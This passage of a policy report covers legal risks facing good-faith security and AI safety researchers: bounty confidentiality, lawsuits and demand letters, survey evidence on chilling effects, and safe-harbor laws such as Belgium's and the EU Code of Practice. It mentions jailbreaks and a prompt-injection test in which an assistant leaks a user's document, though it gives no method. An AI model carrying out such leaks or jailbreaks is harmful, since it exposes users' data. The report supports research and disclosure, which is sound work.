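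The agreement should not cover work the researcher did before joining. She also needs permission to warn other developers whose models have the same flaw, because strict confidentiality terms would prevent the sharing that Longpre and Appel recommend. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not protect publication.

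If the company refuses all of this, the researcher can report the flaw without claiming a reward. She should first check when the confidentiality terms begin. Under some programs they apply as soon as she submits a report, and turning down the money afterward would not release her. She should never offer to stay quiet in return for payment, since that could look like extortion even if she means well.

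### Threats, lawsuits and judgments

Legal reprisals range from an angry letter to a court judgment, and lists of incidents often mix them together. There is little systematic evidence, and *Under Pressure* (2026) points out that threats against security researchers have received less study than threats against journalists. The table sorts some of the better-documented cases by how far the reprisal went.

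| Case | How far it went | About an AI model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberLock and the security firm IOActive, 2015 | Threat under copyright law | No | IOActive published a day after the threat became public |
| Facebook and New York University's Ad Observatory, 2020–2021 | Demand letter, then account bans | No | No lawsuit |
| City of Columbus, Ohio, and Connor Goodwolf, 2024 | Lawsuit and restraining order | No | The order barred him from discussing stolen city data |
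| Newag and the group Dragon Sector, 2024 | Two lawsuits | No | Both continuing in May 2025 |
| X Corp. and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2023 | Lawsuit | No | Dismissed in March 2024; X appealed |
| FireEye and the security firm ERNW, 2015 | Court order | No | A German court blocked part of the findings |
| OpenAI and The New York Times, 2024 | Accusation in a defense filing | Yes | No hacking claim against the newspaper |

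Researchers at the Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the project stop collecting data. The researchers carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, though it never sued them. Facebook said an order from the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy. A senior official at the commission replied publicly that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

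X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 for breach of contract and violation of the CFAA, among other claims. The nonprofit had used automated tools to collect posts for reports that criticized X for allowing hate speech and misinformation. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had asked for the advertising revenue it lost after the reports, a very different kind of loss from the cost of serving web pages to an automated tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* says the institute and its allies had argued that companies should not use contract claims to recover damages for reputational harm alone.

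X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says that the group and others filed a brief urging the court to uphold the dismissal. It is unclear whether the court has ruled, so anyone relying on the dismissal would need to check the docket. Even if the dismissal stands, it doesn't permit scraping, and a company that asks only for its technical costs might do better than X did.

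In February 2024, OpenAI accused The New York Times, which was suing it for copyright infringement, of paying someone to hack ChatGPT. OpenAI said this person had prompted ChatGPT in ways that broke OpenAI's terms until it reproduced articles. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. In April 2025 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. The dispute matters to researchers because the alleged hacking consisted of prompts.

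No AI developer is publicly known to have sued a good-faith safety researcher for testing its models. The closest case is indirectly connected: X's lawsuit against the center was pending on appeal when xAI bought X in 2025, but it concerns a social network. This record is reassuring about lawsuits but much less so about threats, because the recipient of a lawyer's letter may keep it private. Lawfare notes that even a threat that is never carried out can affect researchers.

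### How to answer a demand letter

A researcher who receives a legal threat should first find out whether it is a demand letter or court papers. A demand letter, often called a cease-and-desist letter, comes from a company or its lawyers, who choose any deadline in it. Court rules set the deadline for answering a lawsuit. In federal court, a defendant normally has 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint, and one who ignores it can lose by default.

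She should then stop testing that company's systems, even if she thinks the demand is wrong, because Power Ventures incurred CFAA liability by carrying on. Stopping the test doesn't oblige her to withdraw an accurate paper. She should keep all her records, switch off automatic deletion and avoid discussing the dispute in messages that the company could later obtain through a court.

Next she needs a lawyer who represents her personally. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) has published a legal guide for security researchers with a section on these letters, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also advises researchers. If her university or employer has lawyers, she should tell them promptly, because the company may contact them too.

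Suppose the auditor in Test B receives a letter claiming $12.5 million under Section 1201 and telling her to stop using the service, delete her data, withdraw her paper and sign a promise never to test the company again. She and her lawyer can consider each demand separately. She can stop using the service immediately. She should keep her data while a lawsuit is possible, because it may be evidence. She can ask the company to identify any errors in the paper, and then correct those that are real. She should not sign the promise without legal advice, since it could create obligations that the law doesn't impose. Her lawyer can dispute the $12.5 million, which rests on a doubtful reading of Section 1201.

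Her reply can be short:

> I have received your letter of May 4. I have stopped sending prompts to your service and am preserving my records. I do not accept the claims in your letter. If you believe any statement in my paper is inaccurate, please identify it by May 18 so I can review it. I attach the research policy you published on February 1 and ask you to confirm that it covers my work. Please send further correspondence to my lawyer.

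The reply doesn't describe how she carried out the audit, because the company could use anything she writes as evidence. Her lawyer may decide to add facts that clearly help, such as that she used a single account in her own name. disclose.io's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* was written to help researchers defend their work and may be useful if the company disputes her methods.

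Publicity sometimes helps. IOActive published its research on CyberLock's products a day after the threat against it became public, and the CDU, a German political party, withdrew a criminal complaint against the researcher Lilith Wittmann in 2021 after a public outcry. Both examples come from *Research Threats*, which doesn't include threats that stayed private. Publicity can also make a company less willing to compromise or reveal details of an unfixed flaw. A private reply is usually the better first step, and the researcher can still send the threat letter to *disclose.io/threats* later.

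If the company sues over what she published, she may be able to end the case early under a state law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are suits meant to punish people for speaking. California and many other states have such laws, and a defendant who wins under California's can usually recover her legal fees. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used California's law against X's state claims. If a court orders the researcher not to publish, she has to obey while she challenges the order.

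## How strong is the evidence that unclear terms suppress reports?

Supporters of safe harbors argue that companies' terms suppress useful work. Showing this would require finding researchers who had the skill, time, money and access for a particular test, but dropped it or kept quiet about the result because of the terms. Researchers who worry about a lawsuit but test and report anyway don't count, and neither do those who abandon an audit because they can't pay for the prompts.

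Unclear terms do harm when they lead a researcher to give up something the company would have allowed or would not have punished. Clearer wording would not help a researcher who obeys a plain ban on jailbreaks, because she needs permission. Most studies don't separate these two situations, and many ask about legal risk in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about terms of service.

Unreported flaws are also hard to count. A company knows how many reports it received but not how many researchers decided against sending one, and nobody can count the flaws that researchers never looked for. A fall in reports may mean that researchers have become more afraid or that the product has improved. Surveys of what researchers gave up miss those who have left the field. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) point out in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability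 Research* that even a researcher who remembers dropping a project may not be able to say which of several reasons decided it.

### How common the fear is

In 2016 a working group convened by NTIA surveyed security researchers and technology companies. Almost 700 parties took part, according to NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Security Disclosure*. Of the 414 that answered the questionnaire for researchers, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw.

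"Might not" describes a hypothetical choice, and in practice 92% of the researchers generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. Those who had taken another route, such as immediate publication, mostly cited frustrated expectations, especially about communication. NTIA concluded, in a report quoted in Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*, that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se" but may change how researchers disclose. A researcher who avoids the vendor may still publish the flaw, so customers can learn about it even without a private report.

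The survey was also open to anyone, and people with a grievance had more reason to take it. The security company Rapid7 gave public links to both questionnaires in its post *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016). About half of the researchers were from the United States, according to Nextgov's *What Hackers Want More Than Cash When They Report Bugs* (2016), so the 60% figure also combines fears about different countries' laws.

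Gamero-Garrido and colleagues emailed survey invitations to 1,369 people who had taken part in mailing lists about vulnerabilities, and 110 vulnerability researchers completed the survey. About half (49%) had at some point feared legal action over their research, 22% had been threatened with it, and two had been defendants in court.

In a 2026 survey, *Under Pressure*, 52% of the researchers had received a legal threat, more than double the share in 2017. Different recruitment could explain the whole gap, since the two journalists who ran the later survey advertised it as a study of threats, while the 2017 invitation mentioned only "challenges". The later survey had 112 respondents, 90 of them researchers and the rest journalists, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. It gives the share of respondents with a legal threat as about half in one place and 69% in another, perhaps because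 the higher figure includes threats to employers.

*Under Pressure* also found that fear of threats had affected the work of 44% of respondents. The question covered threats from criminals as well as companies, and 25 respondents had received threats of violence, so the figure can't be used to estimate the effect of legal threats alone. Among people who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Some of the others had no choice, because an employer withdrew the work rather than risk a lawsuit.

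### Whether fear changes what researchers do

The 2017 survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues comes closest to comparing legal worries with other reasons for not studying a target. The team asked respondents how far they agreed with five statements about why they had decided against studying one. Four were practical: the product was unpopular, the work would take too long, or the researcher lacked data or computing power. The fifth was "concerns with legal challenges". The team put the statements in random order so that respondents would not guess which one it was interested in.

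More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had stopped them from studying a target. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as with the average practical one, and 14% agreed strongly with this reason alone. But 40 respondents strongly disagreed with it, slightly more than the average of 35.5 for the other reasons. Legal risk seems decisive for some researchers and irrelevant to others.

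The survey has several weaknesses. Money wasn't among the five reasons. About a quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target. They may have been cautious without being afraid, or have answered carelessly. Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey. Roughly 26% of respondents (53% of the 49% who had feared legal action) said the fear had made them change or abandon a project. If nobody who failed to complete the survey had changed or abandoned a project out of that fear, the share among everyone invited would be about 2%. The true figure is probably well above that, but the survey data don't show by how much.

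In the written answers, one respondent said they "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another that they destroyed their notes. Others published anonymously or passed their findings to a journalist, so fear did not always keep flaws secret.

The more recent *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with 36 researchers who had experience of legal risk in the United States or Britain, and with eight professionals who support such researchers. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. In their summary of the results, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that participants had abandoned projects, withheld findings and avoided whole areas of research. Some had found security vulnerabilities and not reported them. According to disclose.io's account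 of the study, *Above the Parapets*, three had been offered "life-changing money" for the flaws they had not reported and for their silence.

The interviewees mentioned contract law more often than any other source of legal risk, ahead of the CFAA and the copyright act that contains Section 1201. This is the most direct evidence that terms of service matter, not just criminal law. It doesn't show that unclear wording is the cause, since participants also complained of extensive and onerous restrictions, which may have been clear. Because Park and Thomas selected people who had faced legal risk, their interviews can show that researchers give up work but not how many do. They caution that their data do not support quantitative comparisons.

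The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had earlier interviewed about 20 security researchers found through referrals. They were often unsure how much legal weight a company's terms carried, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. Some used intermediaries to report flaws, and some withheld public disclosure. Gizmodo quotes the center as saying that disclosure was "a common thread" in nearly every documented case of a researcher who suffered for their work. If so, a researcher may feel safe enough to test but not to report. But the pattern is partly inevitable, since companies usually learn about a test only when the researcher discloses it.

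### A before-and-after comparison

*Chilling Effect of the Enforcement of Computer Misuse Act* (Wang, Geng and Kim, 2024) measured what people did before and after a change in the law, whereas surveys and interviews depend on what people say about themselves. In February 2009, China made it a crime to supply programs specially designed for breaking into computers. The law did not target ordinary discussion of how attacks work or how to fix a vulnerability. The study compared such discussion on two Chinese hacking forums with posts on an English-language forum that the law didn't reach, covering more than 250,000 threads by over 50,000 users between May 2007 and March 2011.

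Before the law, security discussion on the Chinese forums and the English one rose and fell together. Afterward it declined on the Chinese forums, and the raw decline was 27% to 34% steeper than on the English one, according to NUS Computing's *The Chilling Effect of Anti-Hacking Laws* (2026). The estimated effect on the average user was only a fraction of 1%, because many users seldom posted about security. Among users who had posted about it before, the effect was about 1%, or nearly 2% in a model that accounted for people's habits.

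This design isolates the cause better, because a worldwide change in interest in hacking should have affected the English forum too. But the Chinese authorities also censored hacking forums after the law took effect, and the platforms removed old material and tightened their moderation, so moderators rather than frightened users may have caused part of the decline. Forum posts also differ from flaw reports, and criminal penalties are very different from losing a chatbot account.

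Newcomers and occasional posters cut back the most, while experienced contributors carried on much as before. If flaw reporting follows the same pattern, surveys of established researchers will underestimate the chilling effect.

### What happens when researchers ask

A researcher who finds the terms unclear can ask the company what it allows. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested this approach before running their survey. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking each for permission to examine the security of one product. Three of the four followed up unanswered emails with a letter to the company's legal department.

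The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, compared with 2 of 20 for the independent researchers. These counts exclude companies that the team might not have reached and exchanges that it ended itself. Only two of the 15 companies that gave permission attached no conditions. Four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a confidentiality agreement.

With only two researchers in each group, the gap may partly reflect their personal reputations. The team also refused phone calls to keep its answers to companies comparable. Of the nine companies that asked for a call, three gave permission anyway and six stopped replying. An ordinary researcher could have taken those calls. The study also shows only how companies respond, and a researcher who gets no answer may test anyway. Still, asking for permission is an unreliable remedy for unclear terms, particularly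 for a researcher without a university affiliation.

Finding people to send the requests was difficult. Three researchers agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from the companies. They were worried about losing funding as well as being sued, because some of their projects depended on money from such companies.

### What is known about AI researchers

Almost all of this evidence comes from software security. No one appears to have published a survey asking a defined sample of AI researchers whether legal fears have changed their work.

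The main evidence for AI is still the informal conversations that Longpre and colleagues described in their 2024 safe harbor paper. They reported that many researchers start work only after seeing others go first, which suggests that uncertainty delays some studies rather than preventing them. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work and that some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. Neither paper shows how common any of this is.

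The academics' 2024 testimony to the Copyright Office adds little evidence. It gave no concrete example of research abandoned because of Section 1201, although people asking for an exemption had every reason to present their best examples. But the proceeding was about copyright law, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence about the effect of terms of service.

The consultations behind *FLARE-AI* suggest that confusion about where to report, rather than fear, may explain some missing reports. Longpre and colleagues spoke to 49 experts in the summer of 2025 and found that many AI researchers didn't know how to report a flaw to OpenAI or Anthropic. Some had asked the team where to send flaws that affected several developers. Many jailbreaks ended up on social media. If a researcher posts a jailbreak there because she couldn't find the right form, the company misses a private report for a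 reason unrelated to fear. A safe harbor would not solve this problem unless the company also made the reporting channel easier to find.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines how AI companies have adapted their bounty and disclosure rules. It can show what the rules invite or exclude, but not how many researchers read them and decided not to report.

The security surveys may not apply well to AI. They asked about legal action rather than account closures, and a survey could find little fear of lawsuits yet miss researchers who avoid a topic for fear of losing accounts they need for other work. But many AI tests need only a few prompts and no break-in, so AI researchers may see less legal risk in this work than security researchers see in taking apart a product.

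### Reasons to doubt a large effect

Many researchers publish jailbreaks despite the terms. In their 2024 safe harbor paper, Longpre and colleagues complain of a chilling effect, but they also cite 20 papers on attacks and red teaming, nearly all from 2023. Several of the coauthors had written some of those papers. However, many of the researchers cited worked at universities, and some of the attacks used models that anyone can download. The list is therefore weak evidence about whether the terms deter independent researchers, or research on subjects more sensitive than a typical jailbreak.

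Lawsuits against good-faith researchers are also rare. In *Security Research Threats*, the advocates at disclose.io tell researchers that a company with a well-managed program will "almost never" take legal action. But the number of lawsuits depends partly on how cautious researchers already are. One respondent to the 2017 survey avoided the products of companies that threaten researchers, and those are the companies most likely to sue.

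Pay and slow replies may matter more than the law. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, first asked 56 bounty hunters what influenced their work. They turned the answers into 54 factors, which 159 hunters then rated, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons. To rank the factors, they used a model that estimates a "worth" for each one from pairs of ratings:

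chance that a hunter prefers factor A to factor B = worth of A ÷ (worth of A + worth of B)

If rewards had three times the worth of reputation, for example, the model would predict that a hunter prefers rewards 75% of the time. Rewards and opportunities to learn were the most important benefits to hunters, and scope was their main reason for choosing one program over another. The biggest problems were unresponsive companies and disputes over reports. Legal safe harbors also mattered to hunters in several contexts.

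These results are good evidence about people who already hunt for bounties. Akgul and colleagues recruited most of their survey respondents by contacting 586 hunters with recent public reports on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, another bounty platform. These hunters have already accepted the legal risk, and many work under programs that offer a safe harbor. Someone who avoided bounties for fear of legal trouble would probably not be in the sample.

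### A model of one report

A calculation with invented numbers shows how pay and legal risk interact. Suppose a researcher has found a flaw and is deciding whether to report it. She has a 20% chance of a $5,000 reward, so the expected reward is $1,000. Writing the report and answering questions will take $500 of her time. There is a small chance that the company will take legal action, which would cost her $100,000.

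| Is the flaw in scope? | Chance of legal loss | Expected reward | Time | Expected legal loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1% | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | –$500 |
| Yes | 0.1% | $1,000 | $500 | $100 | +$400 |
| No | 1% | $0 | $500 | $1,000 | –$1,500 |
| No | 0.1% | $0 | $500 | $100 | –$600 |
| No | 0% | $0 | $500 | $0 | –$500 |

Reporting an in-scope flaw loses money on average if the legal risk is 1% and makes money if it is 0.1%. The break-even risk is 0.5%, where the expected legal loss is $500.

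Unclear terms can stop a researcher from reporting even if the real risk is low. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%, but the researcher can't tell from the company's policy whether it is 0.1% or 1%, and thinks the two equally likely. Her estimate is then 0.55%, which gives an expected legal loss of $550 and a total cost of $1,050. She stays silent, although she would have reported if she had known the true risk. If the true risk were 1%, however, a clear policy wouldn't change her decision.

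If the flaw is out of scope, the researcher earns no reward. Even with no legal risk, she will report only if she values something else, such as a publication or seeing the flaw fixed. The same is true of the auditor in Test B, who has no bounty to claim. Cutting the legal risk from 1% to 0.1% changes the decision only for people who put that other value between $600 and $1,500. Those below the range stay silent at either risk, and those above it report at either. These differences may be one reason the 2017 respondents were so divided about legal concerns.

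Legal risk can still matter to hunters who rank pay highest. In the model, a company could bring a researcher facing a 1% risk to break-even by reducing the risk to 0.5% or by raising the reward from $5,000 to $7,500. Hunters who say they care most about money may have in mind the pay they would need to accept the risk.

Account closures can matter more than lawsuits. Suppose the in-scope flaw from the earlier example, with its 0.1% legal risk, also carries a 5% chance of a ban that would cost the researcher $12,000 in lost work. The expected cost of the ban is $600, which turns her $400 gain from reporting into a $200 loss. A legal safe harbor that removed the risk of a lawsuit would save her only $100, so she still would not report. She would report if a technical safe harbor removed the risk of a ban, because that would save her $600.

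People don't decide exactly like this. A loss of $100,000 would ruin many graduate students, who might reasonably refuse a risk that looks acceptable on average. Other researchers report out of a sense of duty without working out the risk to themselves.

### Grading the evidence

| Claim | Security research | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Many researchers fear legal action | Strong | Weak |
| Fear makes some researchers drop, change or hide work | Moderate to strong | Weak, but plausible |
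| Legal fear sometimes matters more than time, data or computing power | Moderate | Not measured |
| Unclear terms are the cause, rather than clear bans or the law itself | Weak | Weak |
| The number of lost reports is large | Unknown | Unknown |

For security research, the evidence that fear changes some people's behavior is fairly good, because surveys and interviews with different weaknesses gave similar results. The forum study adds some support from observed behavior. The evidence that legal fear can outweigh practical obstacles is weaker, because it comes mainly from one survey with an 8% response rate. The surveys counted people rather than flaws, so there is no basis for a figure such as "a quarter of all flaws go unreported".

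The grades for AI are low mainly because little research exists, not because studies looked for an effect and found none. Suspensions have interrupted some projects, and it is reasonable to expect AI researchers to respond to risk much as security researchers do. A company considering a safe harbor could sensibly act on that expectation, since adopting one requires little and the possible benefit is considerable, but it would be wrong to promise the board a particular increase in reports.

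### A study that would settle more

The simplest test, comparing the number of reports before and after a company adopts a safe harbor, would be hard to interpret. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some model research in January 2024, when AI products were also changing quickly. A more recent comparison would have to account for the large volume of automated reports. Announcing a safe harbor also advertises the company's reporting channel, which could bring in more reports even if nobody had been afraid to report.

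A bounty platform could get stronger evidence by choosing at random when each program adopts the safe harbor. For example, 200 volunteer companies could adopt the same text over a year, with a new group starting each month, while rewards and scopes stayed the same. The people running the study would count only valid reports and separate those from new and regular reporters. If reports rose in each group soon after adoption, but not in the groups still waiting, the safe harbor would be the most likely reason. To test whether publicity alone increases reports, half of the companies could first announce their reporting channel without changing the legal terms.

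That experiment would measure real reports, but not the flaws that people found and kept to themselves. To count those, an AI company could plant harmless flaws in a test version of its product and invite outside researchers to use it. The company could see from its logs who had triggered a flaw and from its inbox who had reported one. It could randomly assign participants to ordinary terms, a legal safe harbor, or a legal and technical safe harbor, and offer everyone the same reward. If 30% of people who found a flaw under the ordinary terms reported it, each group would need about 360 people who found a flaw for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%.

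The sample should include independent researchers and beginners as well as academics. The company would also have to promise an ethics board not to punish any participant, whichever terms they saw. Participants couldn't know about that promise until the end, or the ordinary terms would no longer worry them. An ethics board might reasonably object to this deception. The researchers could then ask participants what they would do under different terms, but that would again measure only what people say.

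## Writing protection into law

A company that has published no safe harbor can still sue an outside researcher, and no company can stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. A legislature can address both problems. How much a law helps depends on a few drafting choices. Most lawmakers who have protected researchers so far were thinking of security flaws.

### The choices in a draft

| Choice | Narrower protection | Wider protection |
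|---|---|---|
| Form | A defense that the researcher raises in court | Immunity, which lets a judge end the case early |
| Research covered | Security vulnerabilities | Any flaw, including discrimination |
| Reporting | A report to the company or an agency by a deadline | No duty to report, or a duty only for dangerous flaws |
| Registration | Approval before the test | None |
| Burden of proof | The researcher proves that she qualifies | The other side proves that she doesn't |
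| Contract terms | The company can still enforce its terms | Terms that forbid the research are void |

A legal defense can get a researcher acquitted, but only after an investigation and perhaps a trial. The police could have searched the homes of the students who wrote to FreeHour even if they had had a perfect defense. Immunity helps sooner, but a judge still has to decide whether the researcher qualifies. A dispute about her motives can take months to settle.

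The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. If a British statute requires a defendant to "prove" a defense, she normally has to show that it is more likely true than not. Under a lighter burden, she only has to produce some evidence for the defense, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. British law already uses the lighter burden for the reasonable excuse defense in section 58 of the Terrorism Act.

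A duty to report quickly suits Test A, in which the researcher knows within minutes that the assistant has leaked a document. It suits Test B badly because the auditor discovers discrimination only after analyzing thousands of answers, and it would be hard to say on which day a 24-hour deadline began.

Legislators often overlook contract terms. A researcher with a defense to criminal charges can still lose her account or be held liable for breach of contract. Some existing laws override terms that restrict testing or publishing. A 2009 European Union directive lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a computer program study and test how it works, and voids contract terms that forbid this. Chatbot customers usually have no copy, so the directive probably doesn't help them. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that penalize individuals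 for publishing honest reviews or assessments. It might protect a researcher's right to publish, but not her use of a script to run tests.

### Belgium, Portugal, Germany and the United Kingdom

The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages member states to protect security researchers but leaves the details to them. Belgium and Portugal have passed such protections into law, while Germany and the United Kingdom have only drafted or promised them.

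| Text | Status | Research covered | Main conditions | Tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, law of April 26, 2024 | In force since October 18, 2024, replacing a version from 2023 | Vulnerabilities in computer systems | First notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72; no publication without the national cybersecurity agency's consent | A |
| Portugal, Decree-Law 125/2025 | In force since April 2026 | Vulnerabilities in computer systems, products and services | Immediate report; several banned techniques; no gain beyond normal pay | A, with some doubt |
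| Germany, Justice Ministry draft of November 2024 | Never enacted | Security gaps in computer systems | Intent to inform the operator, the manufacturer or the federal security agency; access no wider than necessary | A |
| United Kingdom, amendment proposed in the House of Lords | Not adopted | Any access justified in the public interest | The defendant proves the justification | A, and possibly B |

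Under the Belgian law, a researcher who meets the conditions commits no offense. She must act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm, do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify the vulnerability, and notify both the system's owner and the agency. She needs a written agreement to test the systems of certain bodies, such as the intelligence services. The time limit runs from her discovery of a *potential* vulnerability, so the researcher in Test A should send her first notice after the first successful attack and use the rest of the 72 hours to measure how often it works. The agency's control over publication is a real disadvantage for her, but an agency has less reason than the company to hide an embarrassing flaw.

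Portugal added its exemption to its cybercrime law. It forbids techniques such as denial-of-service attacks, phishing, social engineering and malware, and requires the researcher to delete, within ten days of the repair, any data she obtained. Phishing and social engineering ordinarily mean deceiving a person, whereas the researcher in Test A deceives an AI assistant with an email to her own account, and a court ought to see the difference. The rule on money is harder to apply. A bounty may count as normal pay for someone who hunts bugs for a living, but a student who receives her first one can't be sure that hers does.

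Under the German draft, access would not have been "unauthorized", and so not a crime, if the researcher intended to find a security gap and inform someone responsible for it, and if the access was necessary to identify the gap. This exemption might have helped the programmer whom a German court fined 3,000 euros. The governing coalition collapsed within days of the draft's publication, and the proposal lapsed. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research in its 2025 agreement, but that promise is not a legal defense. Researchers in Germany can rely on an exemption only if an amendment has since passed.

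The British Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and has no public interest defense. During debates on what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, members of the House of Lords proposed one for defendants who could prove that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest. Parliament passed the act without it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, if they respect certain safeguards. As described, this defense is narrower than the Lords' proposal and would probably not cover the auditor in Test B.

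The auditor doesn't lose much from her exclusion, because the four texts deal mainly with criminal liability and she is much more likely to face a contract claim or a ban than a prosecution. Their protection also doesn't extend abroad, so a Belgian researcher who tests an American company's chatbot in full compliance with Belgian law can still be sued in California.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

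The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that those models could cause. In July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted to help developers comply. Its chapter on safety and security includes a commitment close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

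Companies that sign the chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to their most capable released models. This access includes the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Signatories publish criteria for choosing the evaluators and promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" over their tests or publications. The promise covers both lawsuits and account suspensions, so it is a legal and technical safe harbor.

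In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. This limit is an improvement on Anthropic's bounty rules, which set no deadline. Anthropic signed the code, so an evaluator it admits under this commitment should have a stronger right to publish than a member of the public who reports through its bounty.

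Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code is voluntary, and signing it does not make its commitments law. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but loses that advantage if it ignores its commitments. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the act itself up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is larger. An evaluator who suffers retaliation can report it to the Commission, but the code gives her no clear right to sue.

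The protection also covers evaluators whom companies admit, for research on systemic risks. Every signatory has to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Test C fits best because it concerns a toxic agent. Test B fits only if a company identifies discrimination by its model as a further systemic risk. Test A shows that one product can leak a user's documents, which is serious for the user but probably not systemic. This is roughly the reverse of the Belgian law, which clearly covers only Test A, the prompt injection.

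### Proposals in Congress

No federal proposal both goes as far as the code's promise against retaliation and covers researchers whom companies haven't chosen. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress to move in that direction with two measures.

The first would extend a Defense Department bug bounty. Congress had already ordered the department to create a bounty for the AI models it was adopting, but it covered only security vulnerabilities. The proposed bill text would add "unsafe model behaviors" and have the department's contracts allow participation where appropriate. A discrimination audit might then earn a reward, but only if the department uses the model. The draft did not require the department to use any model, and it was subject to available funds.

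The second measure was legal protection: Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to extend the safe harbor in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on social media research, to generative AI services. They supplied draft language for the bounty but not for this extension, leaving legislators to resolve the harder questions about good faith, contract terms and closed accounts. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

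Klyman and colleagues went further than the safe harbor paper in answering the worry about misuse. They wrote that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. But a researcher who publishes a working jailbreak can help people who would never have found it themselves, so a legislature would still need rules about publication.

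More recent federal proposals address other problems. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI developers' employees and contractors who report dangers, but not outside researchers. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reported that Senator Ed Markey had proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. Such a board might uncover flaws after an attack, but researchers who could find them beforehand would still need protection.

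The White House sent Congress recommendations for AI legislation in March 2026. Mondaq's *Takeaways From The White House's Framework For Artificial Intelligence* lists their seven subjects, which include child safety, intellectual property and the preemption of state AI laws, but not protection for researchers. The White House did propose something like a liability shield for developers against state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. If Congress preempted state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI developers, a company might argue that a state safe harbor for researchers was such a burden, because the company would have to tolerate tests that its terms forbid.

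### Ten state bills

State legislatures have been more active, but their bills address the duties of developers. The advocates at disclose.io reviewed ten measures from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 24, 2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found that none of the measures created an offense for researchers and none contained a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model.

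That claim concerns people who use AI as a tool, such as a penetration tester who asks a chatbot to help sort the results of a scan. It doesn't directly address people who test the chatbot itself. The statutes with the widest reach give neither group a safe harbor. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. An outside researcher could use that channel, but the law defines such incidents narrowly and doesn't protect her from the company. New York's RAISE Act also mainly sets out what developers must publish and report, and has no safe harbor for outside testers.

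Connecticut's law has the most useful wording. It defines a cyberattack partly as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so a penetration test with the owner's permission isn't one. Michigan's HB 4668 requires developers to plan for any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and makes no exception for authorized work. Disclose.io recommends the Connecticut wording to other drafters but points out that a definition is not a safe harbor. The definition excludes authorized tests from the risks a developer must plan for, but the developer may still treat them as misuse. It also doesn't help most outside testers, because the company never authorized them.

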